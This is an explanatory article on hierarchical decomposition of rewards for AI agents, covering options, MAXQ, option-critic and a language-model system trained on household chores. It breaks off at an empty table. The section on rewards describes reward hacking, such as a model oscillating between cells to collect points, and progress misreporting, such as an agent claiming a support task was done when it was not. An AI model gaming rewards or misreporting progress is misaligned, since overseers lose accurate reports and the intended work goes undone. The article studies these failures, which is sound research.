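# Hierarchical decomposition of long-horizon rewards for AI agents

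## Why long tasks are hard to learn from a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many tasks, the only dependable score comes at the end, such as whether the software passes its tests or the customer's fault is fixed. A long-horizon task needs many dependent actions before anyone can judge its outcome, so a single score at the end gives the agent very little information about which actions mattered. A common response is to break the task into parts. "Hierarchical decomposition" can mean either dividing the agent's decision-making into levels or rewarding the agent for finishing parts of the task. These two methods are easy to confuse, and they carry different risks.

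### The cup task as a decision process

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on household chores such as "clean some cup and put it in cabinet". The chores come from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation in which the agent reads a description of a room and types commands. In a similar example from *ALFWorld* (2020), the player must put a clean cloth in a bathtub. The player opens a drawer, finds only a candle and closes it again, then takes a cloth from the countertop, cleans it at the sink and carries it to the bathtub. The game announces a win only when the cloth is in place. There is no partial credit, because success depends on completing the full instruction, as *Multi²* (2026) describes the benchmark.

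Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the agent is, where the cup is, whether the cup is clean) and a set of actions (go to the sink, take the cup). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. In Peng and colleagues' version of the cup task, that number is 10 on success and zero otherwise, apart from some small penalties added for training. The agent's policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose its next action. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

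Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return from time t as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.99. If the clean cup reaches the cabinet on the twentieth action, the return from the start is 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3. If it takes until the fiftieth, the return is about 6.1. A γ below 1 therefore favours finishing early. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 because episodes are finite, in which case both runs have a return of 10.

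### Value, advantage and training by policy gradient

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state under its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the state's value. Suppose an agent is at the sink with a dirty cup. It cleans the cup 60% of the time, with an expected return of 8, and walks off to the cabinet with the cup still dirty 40% of the time, with an expected return of 3. The value of the state is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, so cleaning has an advantage of +2 and walking off has an advantage of −3.

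Policy-gradient training runs the agent through many episodes, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. If the estimates are good, the agent at the sink soon stops walking off. The training algorithm isn't given the figures 8 and 3, so it has to estimate them from finished episodes. Two algorithms dominate current practice. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict values, and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It runs the same task several times and uses each run's reward minus the group's average as the advantage of every action in that run.

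### What counts as an action for a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so each token could be treated as an action. Yang and colleagues do this for single answers, where the next state is the old text plus one more token. For an agent that uses tools or acts in a simulated kitchen, a more natural unit is the turn, which consists of one complete response by the model and whatever the environment returns. *Self-Credit* (2026) gives a typical formal version. In each turn the model writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation, and after the last turn the whole trajectory gets a single reward of 0 or 1. From here on, a turn is an action, and the interaction history is the state.

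The second half of that convention is an approximation. The history does not show which closed cabinet holds a cup, so *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats the agent as observing only part of the state. For practical reasons, the prompt that Peng and colleagues use also leaves out all but the most recent observations and actions, so an agent that searched a drawer long ago may have no record of it.

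### Fifty turns and one number

Peng and colleagues allow 50 turns per episode. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each turn right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would succeed in only about 7.7% of episodes that take all 50 turns (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). To succeed in 95% of them, it would have to get each turn right with probability of about 0.999.

Failed episodes are also hard to learn from because the final reward of zero doesn't show which turns were wrong. In this model, a failed episode contains on average fewer than three wrong turns and about 47 right ones. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward is called credit assignment, and it is hardest when the reward is sparse, meaning zero on nearly every step. Basic GRPO does not attempt credit assignment within an episode. If two runs in a group of eight succeed and earn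 a reward of 10 each, the group average is 2.5. Every token in the successful runs then gets an advantage of +7.5, and every token in the failed runs gets −2.5, including the tokens with which the agent correctly found the cup and cleaned it. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Over enough episodes the errors do average out, because sound actions turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, but this can be slow. With a success rate of 7.7%, all eight runs in a group fail about 53% of the time. Each reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than for a single-turn answer. This is a rough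 scaling argument, not a measurement, but real tasks do reach such lengths. In one software-engineering setup Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

The 8% figure is pessimistic about real chores, since most slips in a kitchen are recoverable and opening the wrong drawer only wastes a turn. A single reward can teach a good deal. Peng and colleagues used ordinary PPO, without any hierarchy, to raise a small 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 8.3% to 68.2%. The trained agent completed 74.0% of the simple pick-and-place chores, 56.1% of those involving two objects, and 37.5% of those in which it had to find an object and a lamp, then examine the object under the lamp. Peng and colleagues read this as evidence that flat training, with one policy choosing every action at a single level, is less reliable when subtasks depend on one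 another. However, the chores that required heating an object do not fit this pattern neatly, since the agent completed 85.6% of them, a higher rate than for simple pick-and-place. With only three training runs per method, several of these figures also varied by ten points or more.

Larger models and newer algorithms have raised the success rates, but *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes turning sparse outcomes into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, particularly for decisions far from the end of the episode. Judging each step separately is not enough. According to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), credit for a whole episode is coarse, while comparisons between single steps are finer but noisy, and the amount of noise depends on the context.

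### Rewards, and two ways for them to mislead

An outcome reward, like the 10 points for a clean cup in the cabinet, depends only on the final result of the task. The agent receives a process reward for intermediate steps. In mathematics, for example, a trainer can score each line of a solution instead of only checking the answer.

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in a small grid world with a circular track, where the agent earns points for stepping onto certain tiles but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells, repeatedly collecting the points for one tile, even though its written reasoning noted the oscillation. The prompt never told the model to complete laps, which may have contributed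 to this behavior. When Çağatan and Zhao stated the goal to a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, its laps improved considerably, but it remained well behind a reasoning model that had received no such instruction.

The points in the boat race were process rewards, but outcome rewards can also be hacked. If the trainer checks only the final answer, an agent may call a search tool for show and then guess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives this as an example of meeting a procedural requirement without doing the work.

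Progress misreporting occurs when an agent claims that more of a task is done than actually is, whether or not it was rewarded for the claim. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe an agent in a simulated telecom support case that declared the job finished when the customer's connection measured 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps.

Misreporting and reward hacking overlap, but neither includes the other. In ALFWorld, the reward depends on where the cup is, not on what the agent reports, so a false claim of success is misreporting but earns nothing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a grader that relies on the agent's own report may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims to be complete. Training would then penalise the honest report, and misreporting would become a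 way to hack the reward.

### Dividing the policy or dividing the reward

In the cup task, the natural subgoals, intermediate objectives that each guide several consecutive actions, are to find the cup, clean it and put it away. A designer can build these into the policy, so that the agent chooses "find a cup", acts on that for several turns, and then chooses the next subgoal. The classic form of this idea is the option, a sub-policy with rules for starting and stopping. Peng and colleagues write down the training objective for a flat agent and for a two-level agent of this kind, and both contain the same sum of discounted rewards. The two agents differ only in how they produce actions. Dividing the policy this way therefore adds no new reward to exploit, since finding the cup earns nothing in itself and any trick that scores well for the two-level agent would have scored equally well for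 the flat one.

In practice, training code usually adds other terms to the reward. Peng and colleagues deduct 0.1 when the agent breaks the required output format. They also deduct a small amount for each turn on which the two-level agent keeps its current subgoal, so that it doesn't keep the same one for a whole episode. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 76.6% success without this second penalty and 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3 per turn. But at that rate an agent that kept its subgoal for 40 turns would lose 12 points, more than the 10 it earns for completing the task, and it could in principle avoid the penalty by renaming its subgoal at every turn. Peng and colleagues did not observe this. Switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off. Even so, the penalty is a new reward term that an agent might exploit, a risk that dividing the policy alone would not add.

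The other approach deliberately adds new terms to the reward. The designer rewards the agent for reaching subgoals, using either a fixed rule or a staged reward model, which estimates how far a robot has got through its task. The agent gets feedback much sooner, but some of it may reward the wrong thing. Suppose the cup task gave one extra point each time the agent picked up the cup. An agent that finds the cup by turn 10 and then alternates between picking it up and putting it down collects 20 points by turn 50. An agent that picks it up once, cleans it and puts it in the cabinet collects 11. Rewarding only the first pick-up would prevent this particular loop, but the designer has to think of that beforehand.

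Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. They prove that, when every randomized policy is allowed, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. A subgoal bonus that changes the ranking will therefore rank at least one worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict, because training may never find such a pair.

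Leaving the task reward unchanged does not protect against flaws already in it. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible rewards of their grid worlds. Training widened the gap between the score the agent could see and the hidden score that measured what the designer wanted, and finer credit assignment did not close it.

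## Options: sub-policies with rules for starting and stopping

By the late 1990s, researchers had proposed many ways for a reinforcement learner to choose something larger than a single action, under names such as macro-actions, behaviours and subcontrollers. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) replaced these with a single definition, the option, which is still widely used. An option has three parts. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability β(s) that the option stops when the agent reaches state s.

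In the cup task, the option "clean the cup" could be available whenever the agent holds a dirty cup. Its policy would have the agent go to the sink and wash the cup. β would be 1 in any state where the cup is clean or no longer in the agent's hand, and 0 otherwise. When the option stops, the agent picks another one whose initiation set includes the current state.

"Find a cup" is harder to define because the search may fail. A rule such as "give up after ten turns" depends on a count of turns, which the state doesn't include. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything that has happened since the option began. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a simpler method, which is to stop with the same probability on every turn. If β = 0.1 in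 every state without a cup, a failed search lasts ten turns on average, and the agent doesn't have to count them.

An ordinary action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step. The agent can therefore choose an option like "clean the cup" the same way it chooses an action like "open drawer 2", and a designer can add options without removing any actions.

### Decisions that last several turns

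When an agent uses options, its next action depends on both the current state and the option it is running. An agent at the countertop with a dirty cup walks to the sink if it is running "clean the cup" and to the cabinet if it is running "put the cup away". But when the agent chooses an option, it needs to know only the current state. That state and the chosen option determine the probability of each possible end state and duration, as well as the expected reward along the way, regardless of what happened earlier.

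A semi-Markov decision process is a decision process in which each choice can take a different amount of time. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any Markov decision process, combined with any fixed set of options that each run until they terminate, is a semi-Markov decision process. Planning and learning methods that already existed for semi-Markov decision processes, with proofs that they converge, therefore work with options in place of actions.

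The central calculation in these methods is the backup, which works out the value of a choice from the value of the state it leads to. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s at time t, and the option ends k turns later in state s′. The return can be split at the point where the option ends:

Gₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ) + γᵏGₜ₊ₖ

Let r stand for the part in brackets, the discounted reward that the agent collects while the option runs. The expected return from the end state onward is the value of that state, V(s′). The value of choosing option o in state s is therefore

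Q(s, o) = E[ r + γᵏV(s′) ]

where E is the average over the ways the option might turn out. To learn this value from experience, the agent waits until the option ends and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the result it observed:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[ r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here α is the size of the move, and the maximum is the value of the best option available in the end state. When every option lasts one step, this is Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state.

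Suppose the option "find a cup" takes four turns, earns no reward on the way, and ends with the agent holding a cup in a state worth 8. With γ = 0.95, choosing the option is worth 0.95⁴ × 8, or about 6.52. If α is 1, the agent learns this value in a single update. One-step Q-learning, starting from estimates of zero and updating after each turn, would need four runs along the same path. The first run would give the fourth turn a value of 7.6, the second would give the third turn 7.22, the third would give the second turn 6.86, and the fourth would give the first turn 6.52.

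An option's value depends on how long it takes as well as where it ends. If the search took two turns half the time and six turns the other half, its average length would still be four, but its value would be about 6.55. So the agent's model of an option has to combine the probability of each end state with the time taken to reach it.

Options reduce the number of decisions among which the top level must divide the credit. An agent that completes a 50-turn chore with five options has made five choices at that level, and Klissarov and colleagues describe cases in which hundreds of steps reduce to a handful of decisions. The actions inside each option still need credit, unless someone has supplied the option ready-made. Options are not required for carrying a reward back over many turns, since GRPO does this without any backups.

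### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms joined by four hallway cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Each room has two predefined options, one for each of its hallways, for a total of eight. Each option follows a shortest path to its hallway and stops when the agent leaves the room. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

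The first test was of planning, where the agent computes values from an accurate model without acting. It used value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps through all the states and recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The goal was in a hallway. With only single moves available, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, and most states still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every state in the rooms next to the goal. The second sweep covered the rest of the grid, and the planner then had a complete optimal policy.

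Sutton and colleagues describe this case as particularly favourable because some of the options stop at the goal. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where none of the hallway options ends, so those options could not solve the task on their own. With both single moves and hallway options, values spread cell by cell for two sweeps until they reached a hallway, then room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere.

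The results were similar when the agent had to learn by trial and error. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode. When the goal was in a hallway, they kept that lead throughout the experiment. When it was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run. It could only choose to travel between hallways, so it reached the goal only when a move went off course and happened to land there. More training could not fix this, because the best route required single moves that the agent couldn't choose.

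Adding options to the single moves avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee faster planning. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which extra options slowed value iteration when the initial values were too high.

The update described earlier also wastes some experience, because it changes an option's value only in the state where the option began. If an option's choices depend only on the current state, the agent could have started it in any state along the way. In the cup example, the same four turns therefore provide evidence for values of 6.86, 7.22 and 7.6 at the later states. Sutton and colleagues went further and updated every option that would have chosen the action the agent took. In the four rooms, an agent that moved at random learned accurate values for hallway options that it had never selected.

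### Interrupting an option

So far, an agent must follow an option until β ends it, which can be wasteful. Suppose the agent is running "search the drawers" and notices a cup on the countertop. On every turn, it can use the values it already has to compare Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again from the current state. If Q(s, o) is 5 and V(s) is 7, the agent does better to stop searching the drawers and choose again.

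Any policy for choosing options can be changed to end an option early wherever continuing is worth less than choosing again. Sutton and colleagues prove that the new policy is worth at least as much as the old one in every state, and more in any state from which an interruption might occur.

The proof first changes the agent's behaviour during a single option and leaves everything after that option unchanged. Episodes that never reach a point of interruption turn out as before. In the others, the agent replaces a continuation worth Q(s, o) with one worth V(s), which is higher by definition. Interrupting during one option therefore can't reduce the expected return. Repeating the argument for each later option extends this result to a policy that interrupts throughout the episode.

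Interruption can save many steps. In one demonstration, the agent had to cross an open plane as quickly as possible, using seven options that each led straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474. The shortest route possible with free movement took 425, so interruption removed 72% of the excess without any new options. In another task, the agent had to push a mass from rest at one point to rest at another, using one option that stopped it exactly at the halfway mark. With interruption, the agent skipped that stop and took 121 steps instead of more than 200.

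The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true values of its original policy. A learning agent has only estimates, and a bad estimate can make it abandon a good option. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to reconsider. Klissarov and colleagues point out that choosing more often makes an agent more responsive but requires more computation, which for a language model may mean another round of reasoning each time.

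### MAXQ: separating a subtask from what follows it

In the four-rooms example, the designers wrote the options' policies by hand. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, considered this difficult for real problems. His method, MAXQ, requires less of the programmer, who defines a set of subtasks, specifies when each one ends, and lists the actions or smaller subtasks it may use. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask. Subtasks call each other like subroutines in a computer program.

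MAXQ stores the value of a choice in two pieces. If the agent is working on parent task i and chooses subtask a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while carrying out subtask a from state s. The completion function, C(i, s, a), is the discounted reward it expects from the end of a until parent task i is finished. The two functions separately store the averages of r and γᵏV(s′), the two terms of the backup for an option.

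Dietterich's main example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid, which must collect a passenger at one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. Each action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. The task has two subtasks, Get and Put, and both use a third, Navigate, to drive to a marked square. In one state Dietterich works through, the taxi is one square from the passenger. Get takes two actions, a move and the pick-up, so its reward is −2. The delivery then takes seven moves and a put-down, so the reward for completing the task after Get is 20 − 8 = 12. The value of choosing Get is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

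Splitting the value lets the agent reuse what it learns. Driving to the red square earns the same reward whether or not a passenger is in the taxi, so Get and Put can share one set of values for Navigate. Those values also don't need to depend on the passenger's location or destination. Leaving out irrelevant parts of the state is called state abstraction. Without it, Dietterich counts 14,000 values for the taxi, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000, but it needs only 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 if it keeps track of just the taxi's square, the target and the move. In his experiments, MAXQ with state abstraction learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

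The taxi agent loses a point for each wasted move, so its rewards favor speed even within Get. In the cup task, with only an outcome reward, the agent earns nothing while it looks for a cup, whether it searches well or badly. V is then zero for "find a cup", and the whole value of choosing it is in C. An agent trained on this subtask using only the rewards earned within it has nothing to learn from.

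MAXQ therefore lets the programmer attach a pseudo-reward to the states in which a subtask can end. Adding it to the task reward would distort the values that the parent task relies on, so the learning algorithm keeps two completion functions. The agent uses the one that includes the pseudo-reward only to choose actions inside the subtask, while the parent task uses the one without it. A pseudo-reward for holding a cup would then determine how the agent finds a cup, without raising the value of picking up cups when the agent chooses among subtasks for the whole chore.

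### Two doors and two kinds of optimality

A hierarchy limits the policies an agent can follow and may exclude the best one. Dietterich distinguishes two weaker kinds of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Learning to choose among fixed options leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, while MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal one.

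Dietterich illustrates the difference with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. The agent starts in the left room, the goal is in the right room, and the agent loses 1 point per step. Suppose the near door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and leaves only 4. The programmer defines a subtask, "leave the room", that ends at either door with a pseudo-reward of zero. Within that subtask, the agent loses 3 points by going to the near door and 5 by going to the far door, so it learns to use the near door and takes 13 steps to reach the goal instead of the 9 it would take through the far door.

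The hierarchy allows the 9-step route, since an agent can leave the room by either door. That route is hierarchically optimal, and the 13-step route is recursively optimal. The top-level policy cannot choose the shorter route, because "leave the room" is the only exit it can call and that subtask always leads to the near door.

The same thing can happen in a kitchen. One cup might be 3 turns away, with 10 more turns needed to finish the chore, while another is 5 turns away, next to the sink, with only 4 more needed. If the subtask "find a cup" counts only the turns until the agent holds one, the agent will fetch the first cup. The subtask's reward and the task's reward rank the two routes in opposite order, so they are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The agent hasn't exploited anything in the usual sense, but the subtask's reward has made it slower to finish the chore.

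One remedy is to set the pseudo-reward at each door to the value of what comes next, −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one. The totals are then −13 for the near door and −9 for the far one, so the subtask's best policy is to take the far door, which is correct. But finding those values requires solving the rest of the maze first. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves the hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

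It is often simpler to define a separate subtask for each door and let the top level choose between them. The hallway options in the four rooms work this way, each with one target. But the designer has to realise that the choice of door matters.

Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn a subtask without knowing what the subtask is for. This allows Get and Put to share Navigate, and state abstraction depends on it too. If "leave the room" took the goal's position into account, the agent would learn to use the right door, but it would have to relearn the subtask whenever the goal moved.

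A small error in a subtask's definition can not only lengthen the agent's route but keep it from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the agent can also move west, and the programmer treats the right-hand room like the left, so that its subtask succeeds when the agent either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the agent goes back through it, leaves the left room again, and repeats this forever. The programmer can fix this by counting only reaching the goal as success. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make in his experiments and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

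### What the designer has to supply

The early frameworks differ in what the designer must supply. The table includes a third one, the hierarchies of abstract machines that Parr and Russell developed in the same period, for which the designer writes a partial program for the agent. For example, the program might require the agent to pick up an object and carry it to a door, but let it learn which object to pick up.

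| Framework | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns | Type of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Complete sub-policies, with rules for starting and stopping | Which option to choose in each state | Hierarchical |
| Abstract machines | A partial program with some choices left open | The open choices | Hierarchical |
| MAXQ | Subtasks, their end conditions and pseudo-rewards, and the parts of the state each can ignore | A policy for every subtask and for the whole task | Recursive |

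The first row describes the form of options that demands the most from the designer. Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can learn an option's policy when the designer supplies only a subgoal. They gave a value of 1 to the target hallway and 0 to every other way out of the room, and an agent moving at random learned the values needed to reach each hallway. This saves the designer from writing sub-policies but adds a reward that is not part of the task. Dividing the policy leaves the reward unchanged only when the sub-policies already exist or the agent learns them from the task reward. Sutton and colleagues left open the question of where the subgoals should come from.

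Much of the research since then has tried to answer it. An early method by McGovern and Barto looks for bottlenecks, which are states that appear often in successful episodes and rarely in failed ones, and creates an option to reach each of them. In the cup task, holding a clean cup would be an obvious candidate. But the method needs some successful episodes to find bottlenecks, and an agent has few or none when rewards are sparse.

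Klissarov and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not know what makes a decomposition good, or on which problems finding one is worthwhile. In the trade-off they describe, options can help an agent reach a good policy with less experience, but they can't raise the highest return it could achieve in principle, because single actions can always express the best policy. A ready-made skill for opening doors spares a robot from learning the movements, but it may fail on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

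A badly chosen decomposition can also make learning slower than having none. When the agent must discover the decomposition itself, the search can use more experience and computation than solving the task directly. Klissarov and colleagues see two main ways to make the search worthwhile. The agent can reuse its options across many tasks, or it can start from existing knowledge in recorded data or a language model.

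In recent versions of the second way, a model does the designer's work. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) has a language model break the task into subgoals, but discards any suggestion it makes during training that falls below a confidence threshold. In Peng and colleagues' system for the cup task, the model being trained writes its own subgoals as free text. They say this does not carry options over directly, because there is no fixed list to choose from. Klissarov and colleagues would still count it as hierarchical, because they define hierarchy by how an agent learns its behaviour, not by whether it has a separate network for each level.

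The designer of such an agent still decides what information it gets. MAXQ drops parts of the state that don't affect the subtask, whereas Peng and colleagues' prompt drops old observations whether or not they still matter. But the model also has to learn when to stop pursuing a subgoal, because it outputs either "KEEP" or "SWITCH" on every turn and nobody specifies β in advance.

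## Learning when to drop a subgoal

A language-model agent that writes its own subgoals must decide on every turn whether to keep the current one. If it drops "find a cup" too early, it may go to the sink with nothing to clean, and if it keeps the subgoal too long, it continues opening drawers with a cup already in its hand. Experiments since 2016 suggest that the task reward, the obvious signal for learning this decision, gives only weak guidance about how long a subgoal should last.

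### The termination gradient

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, jointly trained each option's policy, its termination condition, and the top-level policy that chooses among the options. The agent can learn all three from the task reward, without subgoals or pseudo-rewards. The designer supplies only the number of options.

Suppose the agent arrives in state s′ while running option o. It stops the option with probability β and continues otherwise, so the value of arriving there is

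U(s′, o) = (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′)

where Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing and V(s′) is the value of choosing again. The advantage of the current option is A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′), so U is also equal to Q(s′, o) − βA(s′, o). Take the agent that notices a cup on the countertop while it searches the drawers, with Q = 5 and V = 7. The advantage of continuing is −2. With β = 0.1 the value of arriving is 5.2, and with β = 0.2 it is 5.4, so the agent gains by making it more likely that the search stops here.

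The termination gradient applies this to all states and options:

∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s′, o) × ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ × A(s′, o)

J is the expected return and ϑ stands for the parameters that determine β. The weight μ(s′, o) measures how often the agent arrives in s′ while running o, with later arrivals discounted. Training lowers β where continuing is better than choosing again, which makes the option last longer, and raises β where continuing is worse. Bacon and colleagues describe this as a gradual version of interruption. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) restates the rule in the same form.

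In the four-rooms grid, the agent learned options from scratch about as fast as agents without options learned the task. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, which Sutton and colleagues had picked by hand. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent with options recovered faster than those without.

### Why learned options shrink

On Atari games, with options represented by deep neural networks, the termination gradient tended to shorten the options as training went on. Bacon and colleagues expected this because an agent can solve any Markov decision process with single actions. If choosing an option carries no penalty, the agent can end each one after a single step and choose again without losing any return.

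The formula can also push in that direction. If the top level always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) is the highest Q(s′, o) of any option. The advantage of the current option is then zero if it is the best one and negative otherwise, so the gradient can raise β but not lower it. Value estimates are noisy during training, so a good option will sometimes look slightly worse than another, and β goes up each time this happens.

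The task reward also allows the opposite outcome, in which a single option carries out the whole chore. This is possible in principle because an option's policy can choose a different action in every state. If one option performs better than the others early in training, the top level may pick it more often, which gives it more practice, and the others may never catch up. With either one-step options or one dominant option, the agent can still score well, but it is in effect a flat agent.

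To counter the shrinking, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. An option whose value is within 0.01 of the best then counts as worth continuing, so training makes it run longer.

### Charging for each switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this margin in *When Waiting is not an Option*. They consider an option good if it lets an agent with limited computing time learn and plan faster. Choosing an option takes computation, but following one takes almost none, so they penalize the agent by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches.

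Long options spread the penalty η over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ on each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, that is about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that always stops after one step. The penalty changes A(s′, o) to A(s′, o) + η in the termination gradient. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains η as the margin by which another option must be better before it replaces the current one.

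Harb and colleagues considered two ways to apply the switching penalty η. The trainer can subtract it from the reward, so that the agent's value estimates include all the switching penalties it expects later. Or the trainer can leave the rewards and values alone and add η only in the termination update, which gives the same rule as Bacon and colleagues' margin of 0.01.

Without a cost for ending an option, the probability of termination in the Atari experiments quickly rose to 100%. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, an agent trained with a cost kept each option along a stretch of path and ended it at certain intersections, where it had a choice to make. When the size of the cost, η, was 0.02 and the cost was applied only in the termination update, the agent scored higher than the agent without a cost in all four games, with 880 against 512 in Amidar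 and 20,100 against 2,625 in Hero. Results were erratic when the cost was included in the reward, with Asterix scores of 700 at η = 0.010 and 8,700 at η = 0.025. The right η also depends on the size of a game's rewards, so a designer has to tune it for each task.

### One language model, three decisions

Both of these methods choose from a fixed list of options, whereas HiPER, the system Peng and colleagues built for the cup task, writes its own subgoals. On every turn, a single language model writes three short blocks of text in order: KEEP or SWITCH, the subgoal, and an action. If it writes KEEP, it must copy the old subgoal word for word, and if it writes SWITCH, it must write a new one. The prompt describes the new subgoal as something achievable in a few actions and smaller than the whole task. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the action depends on the subgoal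 written before it.

Peng and colleagues print one episode in which the trained agent must cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent starts with the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and keeps it while checking three countertops. As soon as it picks up a cup, it switches to "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet", and after cooling the cup, it switches to putting the cup away. Both switches come at sensible moments, although the agent had found the cup but not yet cooled it when it dropped the first subgoal.

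### Three advantages

Each kind of decision needs its own credit, so HiPER trains a critic with two outputs. H(s) estimates the return when the agent chooses a new subgoal in state s, and L(s, o) estimates the return when it acts under subgoal o.

The advantage of an action starts from the residual, the amount by which one turn went better than the critic predicted:

δₜ = rₜ + γL(sₜ₊₁, o) − L(sₜ, o)

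where rₜ is the reward for turn t. On the last turn before a switch, H(sₜ₊₁) replaces L(sₜ₊₁, o). The action's advantage adds up the residuals from its own turn to the end of the subgoal:

A(action) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later residuals get. This is generalized advantage estimation, a standard method for PPO, except that HiPER stops the sum at the end of each subgoal.

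For the choice of subgoal, HiPER treats the whole stretch of turns as one step, like the backup for an option. If the subgoal lasts k turns, collects discounted reward r, and ends in state s′, then

A(subgoal) = r + γᵏH(s′) − H(s) + γᵏλA(next subgoal)

The last term passes back credit or blame from the subgoals that follow.

The advantage of the decision to keep or switch is

A(switch) = (q − β)[H(s) − L(s, o)]

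Here o is the old subgoal, β is the probability the model gave to SWITCH, and q is 1 if it switched and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over the two possible decisions gives the termination gradient again, since training raises β in proportion to H(s) − L(s, o).

### A failed episode, turn by turn

Suppose an agent has six turns to put a clean cup in a cabinet, for a reward of 10. It finds a cup and cleans it, but then puts it in the fridge and runs out of time. Let γ and λ both be 1, and let the critic's value H be 5 at the start, 7 with a dirty cup in hand, and 9 with a clean one. The values of L at the six turns are 5.5, 6, 8, 8.5, 9 and 0. The last is zero because an agent at the fridge with one turn left can no longer succeed.

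| Turn | Decision and subgoal | Action | Action advantage | Subgoal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
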